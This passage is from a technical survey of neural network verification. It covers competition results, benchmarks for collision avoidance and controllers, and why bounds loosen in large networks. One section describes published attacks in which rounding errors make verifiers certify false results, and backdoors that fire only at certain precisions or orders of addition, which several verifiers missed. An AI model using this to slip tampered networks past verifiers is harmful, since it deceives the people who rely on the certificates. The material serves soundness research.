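| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN, no branching | – | 9 |
| ACT | Abstract bounds, branch and bound | – | 10 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 7 | 12 |
| Agate | Intervals with input splitting | – | 13 |

Zhou and colleagues state that α,β-CROWN also won every competition from 2021 to 2025, which makes this its sixth win in a row. The runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It includes its own version of α-CROWN's slope optimisation.

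SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal tool. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN from auto_LiRPA, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the question. It still finished ahead of four other tools, partly because it entered every benchmark, while nnenum entered 12. Agate also lost points because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

One new benchmark uses image classifiers from recent work on certified training. Before the competition, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on six networks, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is the seven-layer convolutional network from the training experiments, and "wide" marks a version with wider layers.

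| Data and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

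At ε = 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7 has higher clean and verified accuracy than AD-CERT. The wide version looks less robust, but the timeouts make this uncertain. If every undecided image were robust, the wide version's verified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the ordinary version. The 2,994 timeouts alone used about 830 hours of computing.

### How the choice of instances affects the success rates

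The share of benchmark instances a tool solves is not its verified accuracy, because the benchmarks' proposers do not choose images at random. For cifar100 and tinyimagenet, they removed every image that plain CROWN could certify and kept a small proportion of images with known adversarial examples. For the vision Transformers, they removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily certify and images on which an attack succeeded. α,β-CROWN's 62.5% on the Transformers is therefore its success rate on images of intermediate difficulty, and its rate on all correctly classified images could be higher or lower.

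How the networks were trained matters too. The training loss for the cifar100 networks included bounds from CROWN, and one of the two vision Transformers was trained with a small interval loss. The cora benchmark compares ordinary training with two methods that make verification easier. Its networks have seven layers of 250 neurons, far fewer neurons than the residual networks have, but α,β-CROWN proved only 22 of the 49 specifications it could not refute.

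Time limits differ widely between benchmarks. In 2026 they averaged 20 seconds per instance for safeNLP, 30 seconds for cora, about 100 seconds for cifar100 and 20 minutes for vggnet16. The cora team chose a short limit to reward fast tools. Tools would settle more instances with longer limits, but probably not many more on the hardest networks, where each further split can double the number of cases.

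The number of specifications proved can vary even on a benchmark with the same name. On cifar100, Zhou and colleagues proved 131 in their own tests with clipping and cuts, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 at the 2025 competition, also with clipping. Differences in hardware, settings or selected images may explain the gap.

Tool developers also propose many of the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's team proposed or helped propose seven of the 25 in 2025, including cifar100, tinyimagenet and vit. This probably helped, since a team knows which operations its own benchmarks contain. But α,β-CROWN also came first on cora and relusplitter, which the developers of CORA and NeuralSAT proposed.

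### Aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu benchmark applies ten specifications to the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues studied, each with 300 ReLUs. Four of the specifications apply to all the networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances.

In 2017, proving just the "clear of conflict" specification took about 110 hours, not counting timeouts. By 2025, the time limit was 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. On the first instances in the results, α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds, including about 6 of start-up time, and nnenum took less than 2 seconds without a graphics card. Most of the gain since 2017 must come from the algorithms, although hardware has also improved.

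Engineers can now run such proofs from commercial software. MathWorks' tools have included a guided example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, since the first release of 2026. The example is one step in a series on verifying and deploying these networks.

Each certificate covers one network and one box of inputs, such as all states in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It proves that the five scores meet the stated condition for every combination of values in the box, but only for a single decision. Whether a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart also depends on how the aircraft move, how the pilots or autopilots respond and how accurate the sensors are, none of which the specification includes.

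The older file format for specifications made it hard to express comparisons between two runs of a network. A version introduced in 2026 can describe several networks, or several copies of the same one, in a single specification. Two new benchmarks, with 50 instances each, use this version on the ACAS Xu networks. One concerns monotonicity, the requirement that an output never falls (or never rises) as a given input increases. A monotonicity certificate covers pairs of inputs, so the verifier has to bound two copies of the network together.

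### Controllers: stability and safety

A controller is a program that repeatedly measures the state of a system and chooses an action. Proofs that a neural controller is stable usually use a Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity mentioned earlier. If V decreases at every state with V(x) < c except the resting state, a system that starts in this region can never leave it, because leaving would require V to rise. Under mild conditions, the system also settles at the resting state.

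The lsnc_relu benchmark tests this for a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. It combines the controller, the Lyapunov function V and the equations of motion into one network with six inputs and only 275 parameters. Each of the 80 instances covers the states in a ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂ with randomly chosen limits. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of them and refuted 12, and no other tool solved any. The time limits averaged about 27 seconds in 2026, but a proof for a complete region can take much longer, as with the quadrotor controller that needed 22 hours.

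A certificate for one ring proves the Lyapunov condition only in that ring, so a stability proof needs rings that together cover the region. This benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The certificate applies to that model and does not bound the difference between the network and the real equations.

Another benchmark, cersyve, concerns safety certificates, which are networks that mark some states of a system as safe. The tools try to prove that every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraints, and that the controller never takes the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. Together, these properties guarantee safety indefinitely, as long as the system starts in a marked state and behaves like the model. The systems have two to six state variables, and each specification covers the entire bounded state space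 instead of a small ball around one point. Of the 12 instances in 2025, α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted six. NeuralSAT proved four, and PyRAT proved two.

Controllers that use cameras are harder to specify, because nobody can write down the set of all images a camera might record. The linearizenn benchmark avoids this problem for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It puts an image generator in front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. The specification requires the steering output to stay within a band around a simple linear rule. In 2025, six of the seven tools solved all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

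### Controllers over many steps

The properties above concern a single step. If there is no Lyapunov function or safety certificate to extend them to all later steps, a verifier can instead follow the system for a fixed number of steps. Akinwande and colleagues write the next state as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B·u(xₜ) + εₜ)·δ,

where F describes how the system moves by itself, u is the neural controller, B translates its output into motion, εₜ is a bounded disturbance and δ is the length of a time step. They want to prove two properties for every starting state in a given set. The "avoid" property requires that no trajectory enters an unsafe region at any step up to T. The "reach" property requires that for each starting state there is a step at which the system is inside the goal region, whatever the disturbances.

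Bounding one step at a time and passing a box of possible states to the next step loses too much information. Suppose the state x lies in [−1, 1], the controller's output is −0.5x, and the next state is the sum of the two. The state halves at every step. But a verifier that bounds the controller separately keeps only the range of the controller's output, [−0.5, 0.5], so it puts the next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps its bound has grown to about 58, although the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

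Akinwande and colleagues therefore build a single computation graph that contains a copy of the controller and the equations of motion for each step. They can then propagate linear bounds from a late state back to the starting state, which lets terms from different steps cancel. If the bounds are too loose, their algorithm, CLIPPER, splits either a neuron in one copy of the controller or the range of one state variable at one step. Splitting a state variable's range tightens the linear bounds on every equation that uses that variable.

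The graph grows with the number of steps. Over 20 steps, a controller with 100 ReLUs adds 2,000 ReLUs to the graph, in addition to the relaxed equations of motion. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but they say existing solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of practical autonomous systems. Their certificates hold only at the model's discrete time steps up to the chosen horizon, so they do not cover the motion between steps or anything after the last one.

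ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" for verifying systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, has a category for neural controllers. In 2026, four tools worked on its 12 benchmarks. Sasaki et al. describe the category as complementary to VNN-COMP because it checks how the whole system behaves over time, while VNN-COMP checks specifications of the network alone. Benchmarks such as lsnc_relu blur this distinction by building the equations of motion into the network. Sasaki et al. caution that agreeing on common benchmarks required compromises, which may favour some tools. With so few participants, the results are weaker evidence than VNN-COMP's of how the methods compare.

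### Bounds on Shapley values

Linear bounds can also put provable limits on an explanation of a network's output. A common kind of explanation, the Shapley value, measures how much each input contributed to the difference between the network's output at the actual input values and its output at baseline values, such as those of a grey image. If the inputs are switched from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in random order, the Shapley value of input i is the average change in the output when input i switches.

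With n inputs, computing the exact average can require the output for all 2ⁿ combinations of switched and unswitched inputs. Sampling some of the orders gives an estimate, but no guaranteed bound on its error. To get a guaranteed range, a verifier can represent each input j by a number mⱼ that is 1 if the input has switched and 0 if it has not. The network's inputs are linear functions of these numbers, so computing them adds only a linear layer to the graph. The verifier can then let every mⱼ except mᵢ vary over [0, 1] and bound the change in the output when mᵢ goes from 0 to 1. These bounds hold for every order of switching, so they also hold for the average.

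In the example network, f = 6 at the baseline (0, 1) and f = −33 at the actual input (2, 1.5). Switching x₁ to its actual value changes f by −36 if x₂ is still 1, and by −42 if x₂ is already 1.5. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these changes, −39, and that of x₂ is 0.

We can bound the value of x₁ without trying both cases by letting x₂ vary over [1, 1.5]. All the ReLUs are then stable for both values of x₁. The output is 6x₂ when x₁ = 0 and −24 − 6x₂ when x₁ = 2, so the change is −24 − 12x₂, which lies between −42 and −36. The verifier can narrow this range by splitting on whether x₂ has switched. In a random order, x₂ switches before x₁ half of the time, so the two cases have equal weight and their average is exactly −39. With many inputs, branch and bound could split on the most influential ones and leave the rest as ranges, but reaching the exact value might still take 2ⁿ⁻¹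 cases for n inputs.

The certificate covers one input, one output and one baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the explanation completely. If the baseline is (2, −1), x₁ does not change, so its Shapley value is 0 and that of x₂ is −15.

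## Rounding errors and faults in verifiers

The soundness proof for linear bound propagation assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, both the verifier and the deployed network use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the results of most operations. Verifiers can also contain programming errors. Either problem can lead a verifier to certify a false statement.

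### How rounding can reverse a margin

Networks commonly run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. After 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, the next number it can represent is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again under the usual rounding rule. The order of the additions then changes the result:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0
16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1.

Suppose a network computes the correct class's score as 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, and another class always scores 0.5. The exact margin is 0.5, so a correct proof certifies the network. But in 32-bit floating point, adding from left to right loses the 1 to rounding, so the computed margin is −0.5 and the network picks the wrong class. If the two classes swap scores, the exact margin is −0.5, but a verifier using the same arithmetic gets 0.5 and certifies a false statement.

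Ordinary networks rarely add numbers of such different sizes. Each 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so rounding usually matters only when the true minimum of a margin is very close to zero. The proved bound may not show whether the minimum is that close, because branch and bound stops as soon as the bound is positive.

### Attacks on verifiers in 2020 and 2021

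Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to exploit rounding errors systematically. Their main target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the commercial solver Gurobi. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, found the input with the smallest margin in the ball around that image, and made tiny random changes to that input until rounding flipped the network's prediction.

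They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 images, using five implementations of the networks' convolutions and without tampering with the weights. Of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 82 produced a misclassified image inside a ball that MIPVerify had certified. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN was harder to exploit. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove a margin so close to zero. Jia and Rinard then designed a network specifically to make CROWN certify wrongly. One neuron's input had a maximum of exactly zero, so CROWN proved that the neuron always stayed inactive, but rounding could push the neuron's output above the rival class's score of 10⁻⁷. They note that further layers could multiply both scores by 10⁷ to make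 them look normal.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues also designed a network to fool verifiers. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), this network caused numerical errors in the optimisation solvers that some complete verifiers use, but verifiers based only on bound propagation do not have this weakness. The 2021 work also showed how to add a backdoor to an existing network in the same way, as a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers.

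### Networks that change when deployed

Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors proves statements about the network as computed in exact real arithmetic. Szász and colleagues argue that the deployed network is a different function, because its output depends on numerical precision and the order of additions. That order can vary with the software library, the hardware and the number of images processed at once.

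They demonstrated this with a handwritten-digit classifier from Wong and Kolter's work. They added neurons that sum constants, much like the example above, to each of five copies and used the result to trigger a backdoor. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% in normal operation and 0.11% with the backdoor active. The backdoor was active in one copy under 32-bit arithmetic and in another under 64-bit arithmetic. In the other three copies, called Order1, Order2 and Order3, it depended on the order of additions. Across eight deployment environments, it was active in five for Order1, one for Order2 and none for Order3. On a graphics card, processing ten images at a time instead of one restored Order1's normal accuracy in both software libraries tested.

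Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on 100 test images. They counted a backdoor as caught if the verifier certified none of the images. In the precision test, every verifier received the copy that misbehaves in 32-bit arithmetic, except the 32-bit version of β-CROWN, which received the other copy.

| Verifier | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 | Zombori and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
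| MIPVerify, MN-BaB | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| β-CROWN (64-bit), GCP-CROWN | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| β-CROWN (32-bit) | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Not tested |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| RefinePoly | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| RefineZono | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Solver error |

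Order3 shows why careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough. Its trigger adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³, which gives 512 even in 64-bit arithmetic. A computer that starts with 2⁵³ loses every 1 to rounding and gets 0. A verifier that uses intervals, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up, gets only 512 if it adds the ones first, so it misses the 0. If it starts with 2⁵³, it gets [0, 1024], which covers both results. Szász and colleagues proved that such an interval always contains the exact value, but that for any rounding rule the deployed network uses, some sums and orders of addition give an interval that misses a possible output. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

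These backdoors require someone to tamper with the weights, so they mainly endanger people who verify networks from untrusted sources. Order3 is also a demanding test, since its backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments. The precision backdoor is harder to dismiss, because all the 64-bit verifiers missed it and it is quite plausible that someone would verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and deploy it in 32-bit.

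### Planted counterexamples

Programming errors in a verifier are hard to detect on instances whose answer nobody knows. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for all the vision Transformer instances. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs were later found to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance, each near the edge of a ball around a random input. The networks were trained to misclassify these planted points by a small amount while resisting attacks on the rest of the ball, two aims that conflict. Of 260 planted points in 26 small networks, 206 were real counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary instances, so that developers cannot assume every instance is false.

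With neuron splitting, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported proofs for all ten instances with hidden counterexamples on two networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean. The fault was in auto_LiRPA, a library both verifiers use. Its code was correct only for windows that move by their own width, and it computed wrong bounds without warning for other step sizes. The developers fixed the library after receiving the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. The verifiers had agreed on false results because they shared code, so checking verifiers against each other can miss such faults.

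The 2023 version of Marabou falsely reported proofs for 19 of the 20 vision Transformer instances with hidden counterexamples, and for all ten such instances on one tanh network. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, but neither supports the Transformers.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues also deliberately inserted errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the networks. The benchmark did not detect the errors until they shrank the input region and the intermediate bounds by 26% to 50%, or made the verifier skip 38% to 45% of the new cases at each split. The bounds on these networks are probably so loose that a verifier with a smaller error still cannot complete a false proof.

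A version of the benchmark entered the competition in 2025. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its public description said that every instance had a counterexample, so developers knew in advance that any proof would be wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* omits this statement from its description of the benchmark, which now has 60 instances on two networks. Another benchmark, sat_relu, encodes 100 random logic formulas as networks. Its proposer knows the answers because he generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas.

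In the 2026 regular track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, and listed none for vibecheck or PyRAT. These counts include missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many false proofs each tool reported.

### Numerical tolerance in the competition

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small amount. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct, because a specification may hold as written but fail once its constraints are relaxed.

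The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed region. The organisers then run the network on this input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the specification without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid, and tools that reported a proof lose points. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised.

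Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. The organisers acknowledge that the reference run also rounds. In principle, a tool could lose points for a proof that is correct in real arithmetic if rounding in the reference run changes the sign of the margin.

### Reducing or containing rounding errors

The remedy that adds the least computation is a safety margin. The verifier can require a lower bound above a small positive threshold, or verify a slightly larger ball than necessary. Either option adds almost no computation, but some borderline images can no longer be certified. Choosing the threshold is difficult. When a computer adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this limit is about 0.006, although the actual error is usually much smaller.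 *TAO* (2025), which computes such limits for single operations, calls it impractical to propagate them through a whole deep network. A threshold based on experience may be adequate for an ordinary network, but Jia and Rinard stress that it guarantees nothing, because a malicious designer can magnify the errors.

Higher precision reduces the verifier's rounding errors. In 64-bit arithmetic, the relative error of each operation is at most about 10⁻¹⁶, but every number takes twice the memory of a 32-bit number, and most graphics cards compute more slowly. Exact rational arithmetic would remove the errors, but its speed on networks is untested. The result would also apply only to a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard had found no deep learning library that supports this.

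Outward rounding means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as in the interval example for Order3. This accounts for the verifier's rounding errors, but slightly loosens the bounds and adds operations. To cover the deployed network too, the verifier must follow that network's precision, rounding rule and order of additions. This is possible only if the deployment always computes in the same way, and switching to a faster convolution algorithm could invalidate the certificate. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend specifying which implementations a verifier's results cover.

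Another option is to restrict the network's weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that every exact sum is a multiple of some step s. If the rounding error stays below s/2, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s recovers the exact value. The network then behaves the same way in every environment that meets this error bound, but its weights and activations are coarser.

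α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and its developers' description for the 2026 competition does not mention outward rounding. DeepPoly and DeepZ track upper and lower rounding limits. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on CPUs but not on graphics cards, which the tool can also use. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within its computed bounds, which can expose programming errors but cannot rule them out.

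### Proofs for a separate checker

Anyone can check a counterexample to a specification by running the network on it. When the specification is true, the verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program checks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) argues for this approach because verifiers are so complex that proving their code correct is usually infeasible, whereas a checker can be small enough to verify.

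*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree that copies the verifier's case splits. At each leaf, a list of multipliers shows that no input in that case violates the specification. For the example network, a proof of f > −34 needs three leaves: b₁ ≤ 0; b₁ ≥ 0 with a₁ ≤ 0; and b₁ ≥ 0 with a₁ ≥ 0. In the last case, f = −12x₁ − 6x₂ + 5r₂, and a violating input would have to satisfy all of these constraints:

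| Constraint | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −12x₁ − 6x₂ + 5r₂ ≤ −34 | The input violates the specification | 1 |
| −3x₁ + 4x₂ − r₂ ≤ 0 | r₂ is at least a₂ | 1.5 |
| −r₂ ≤ 0 | r₂ is never negative | 3.5 |
| x₁ ≤ 2 | The input is in the allowed region | 16.5 |

Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results cancels x₁, x₂ and r₂ and leaves 0 ≤ −1, so no such input exists. The checker only has to confirm that the multipliers are nonnegative, that all the variables cancel and that the right-hand side is negative. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) specifies the same three tests in exact rational arithmetic. How the verifier found the multipliers doesn't matter, so its rounding errors and bugs cannot make an invalid proof pass. However, the proof applies to the real-number network and does not protect against the backdoors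 of Szász and colleagues.

Marabou can produce such proofs for several piecewise-linear activation functions, and it includes a checker. Researchers have since written a checker in a language that also let them prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it the first certified proof checker for neural networks.

The main drawback is the size of the proof, which grows with the number of cases. A proof for the quadrotor controller that needed 1.1 billion cases would probably have hundreds of millions of leaves. Elboher, Isac and colleagues try to make proofs smaller in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Their method verifies a simplified network whose possible outputs include those of the original, and produces a proof only after that succeeds. The full proof has two parts, one for the simplified network and one showing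 that the simplification is valid. The competition does not yet require proofs, but its organisers call this a longer-term goal.

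## Why the bounds loosen as networks grow

Rounding errors are usually far smaller than the errors from the relaxations. Interval arithmetic ignores how a layer's values depend on one another, so its bounds loosen even in a network with no nonlinear operations. Linear bounds pass through weighted sums without loss and become loose only at unstable neurons. But large networks have many unstable neurons, and an error at one can increase the errors at others.

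### Products of absolute weights

Suppose each input of a linear layer can move by up to some radius from its centre. Interval arithmetic finds the radii of the outputs by multiplying the input radii by |W|, the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. After L linear layers, it has multiplied the original radii by |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|. The true multiplier is |W_L ⋯ W₁|, which takes absolute values after multiplying the matrices, so terms with opposite signs cancel first.

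In the earlier example, where y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, applying the layer twice gives 2x₁ and 2x₂, so the true radius doubles every two layers. The radius computed by interval arithmetic doubles at every layer. After ten layers, the true radius is 32ε and the interval radius is 1,024ε.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) defines the "tightness" of interval bounds as the true radius divided by the interval radius, so a tightness of 1 means the bounds are exact. The paper calculates tightness for linear networks with random weights. In a two-layer network with d hidden neurons, the true radius depends on sums of d products with random signs, which grow like √d, while the interval radius depends on sums of their absolute values, which grow like d. The tightness is therefore about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 neurons. ReLUs raise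 this by a factor of about √2.

Depth has a much stronger effect. For L layers, the tightness is at most the two-layer value for the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). In a seven-layer linear network with at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, intervals are therefore more than 5,000 times too wide. Scaling the weights changes both radii by the same factor, so initial weights that keep interval widths constant across layers do not make the intervals tighter.

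Training can change this completely. The table shows measurements on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. COLT is a certified training method that uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. The accuracies for both come from earlier publications.

| Training | 2/255: clean | 2/255: tightness | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: tightness | 8/255: certified |
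|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Interval bounds are about 1,000 times too wide on the network trained adversarially for ε = 2/255, but only about 2% too wide on the interval-trained network for ε = 8/255. At ε = 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy even though its interval bounds are about 30 times too wide. A network can therefore be provably robust without tight interval bounds, if the verifier uses a tighter method.

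These figures are for very small regions, in which no ReLU input changes sign. They therefore measure the effect of ignoring dependence but not the errors from unstable neurons.

### How one error causes the next

A linear bound is exact at a stable ReLU, so a small error in an intermediate bound may do no harm. Suppose a neuron's input truly ranges over [1, 3]. If earlier errors widen the interval by 0.5 on each side, it stays positive and the relaxation is still exact. If they widen it by 1.5, to [−0.5, 4.5], the verifier must treat the neuron as unstable, and the chord rises up to 0.45 above the ReLU. If they widen it by 3, to [−2, 6], the maximum gap grows to 1.5, and the triangle between the chord and the ReLU has more than five times the area.

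The wider triangle then loosens the intervals of the next layer. The chord is furthest from the ReLU at zero, where the gap is |l|u/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the interval's width. For example, in a network where every neuron has 100 unstable inputs with weights of 0.1 and every true interval has width 1, the gaps above the ReLUs alone can make the upper bounds in the next layer 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5 too high. The intervals there can then be 3.5 wide, so the error can reach 8.75 in the following layer and 24.4 in the one after that.

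In this simple model, the errors keep growing if the absolute weights on a neuron's unstable inputs add up to more than 4, and level off if they add up to less. Real errors are smaller because the gaps do not all reach their maximum at the same input. But the model shows why certified training helps by shrinking the weights and making neurons stable.

Mao, Müller and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii researchers usually test. At that rate, a network with 100,000 neurons would still have about 1,000 unstable ones.

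### The radius

In the example network, the errors grow with the radius ε of the region around (0, 1). The linear bounds in the table come from a backward pass with lower slopes of 0 and intermediate bounds computed by interval arithmetic, the same method that gave −42 earlier.

| ε | ReLUs unstable according to intervals | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
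| 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.97 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −17.5 | −11.67 | −6.5 |
| 1 | 3 | −32 | −24 | −16.5 |
| 2 | 3 | −56 | −42 | −33 |

At ε = 0.1 every ReLU is stable, so the linear bound is exact. This happens in any ReLU network when the radius is small enough, unless a neuron's input is exactly zero at the centre.

At ε = 0.2, all of the linear bound's error comes from one loose intermediate bound. Interval arithmetic gives b₁ an upper bound of 1.2, although its true maximum is −0.4, so the verifier relaxes a ReLU that is always inactive. A separate backward pass from b₁ would find the true maximum and make the output bound exactly 4.6. At larger radii the ReLUs really are unstable, and better intermediate bounds remove only part of the error.

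### Depth, width and the number of inputs

Mao, Müller and colleagues used interval training on CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers at ε = 2/255. The share of training images that intervals could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though a deeper network should be able to fit those images better. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width kept raising this share, though by less each time. These results agree with the calculation for random weights, in which tightness falls exponentially with depth but only as 1/√d with width.

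On test images, the gains from width are small. At ε = 2/255, doubling the width raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with interval training and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. The paper states that extra width helped in all settings, but its results show a slight fall for interval training at 8/255, from 34.17% to 33.98%. A wider network also gives branch and bound more neurons to split, which may be why the wide CNN-7 in the 2026 competition timed out more than twice as often as the ordinary one at 2/255.

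The number of inputs matters because an ℓ∞ ball lets all of them change at once. Suppose a first-layer neuron has n inputs with weights of size 1/√n, a common scale for initial weights. Its pre-activation interval then has radius ε√n, which is about 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image and 388ε for the 150,528 inputs of VGG-16. This interval is exact, so no method can narrow it, and a wider interval is more likely to contain zero. Convolutional neurons take input from only a small patch of the image, which delays the effect until the deeper layers. If only a few pixels can change, as in many of the VGG-16 instances, most of the effect disappears.

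Compressing the input does not necessarily keep the bounds tight. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so a network could compress each one to k numbers and reconstruct it perfectly. Mao, Müller and colleagues analysed what this does to a box of inputs when the images lie in a random k-dimensional subspace. With many pixels and k = 100, interval arithmetic makes the box's radius about 64 times as large. Even the smallest box that contains all the true outputs has about eight times the original radius, although the network leaves every real image unchanged.

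### The single-neuron barrier

Better slopes and intermediate bounds can tighten a linear bound only up to a limit, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. This limit applies to every method that replaces each neuron separately with a convex region.

The graph of an unstable ReLU on [l, u] consists of two line segments, and any convex region that contains both also contains the triangle between them. A method that relaxes each neuron separately must therefore allow every combination of values that the triangles allow. The linear programme minimises the output over exactly these combinations, so no such method can give a higher lower bound from the same intermediate bounds. The same reasoning applies to the intermediate bounds, one layer at a time. In the example network, the limit is −36.75 and the true minimum is −33.

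Salman and colleagues proved that a dual method that keeps the exact ReLU instead of the triangle relaxation gives the same value as the linear programme, so it does not avoid this limit. Their proof also covers the sigmoid, tanh and max pooling with non-overlapping windows.

To measure the remaining gap, they solved the linear programme with the tightest intermediate bounds it allows. They compared the result with the fast dual method of Wong and Kolter and with an exact mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per problem. The table shows the robust error, which is the share of handwritten digits for which the network misclassifies some input in the ball. All the networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Where the mixed-integer solver ran out of time, its column gives a range.

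| Training | ε | Exact solver | Linear programme: at most | Fast dual method: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the ordinary network at ε = 0.02, solving the linear programme exactly improves the fast method's result by 8.7 points. The barrier accounts for at least another 12.9 points of the gap to the true error, because the exact solver showed that this error is at most 13.48%. For the adversarially trained network, the barrier accounts for at least 27 points. For the network trained on the dual bound, the linear programme's result is less than three points above the true error.

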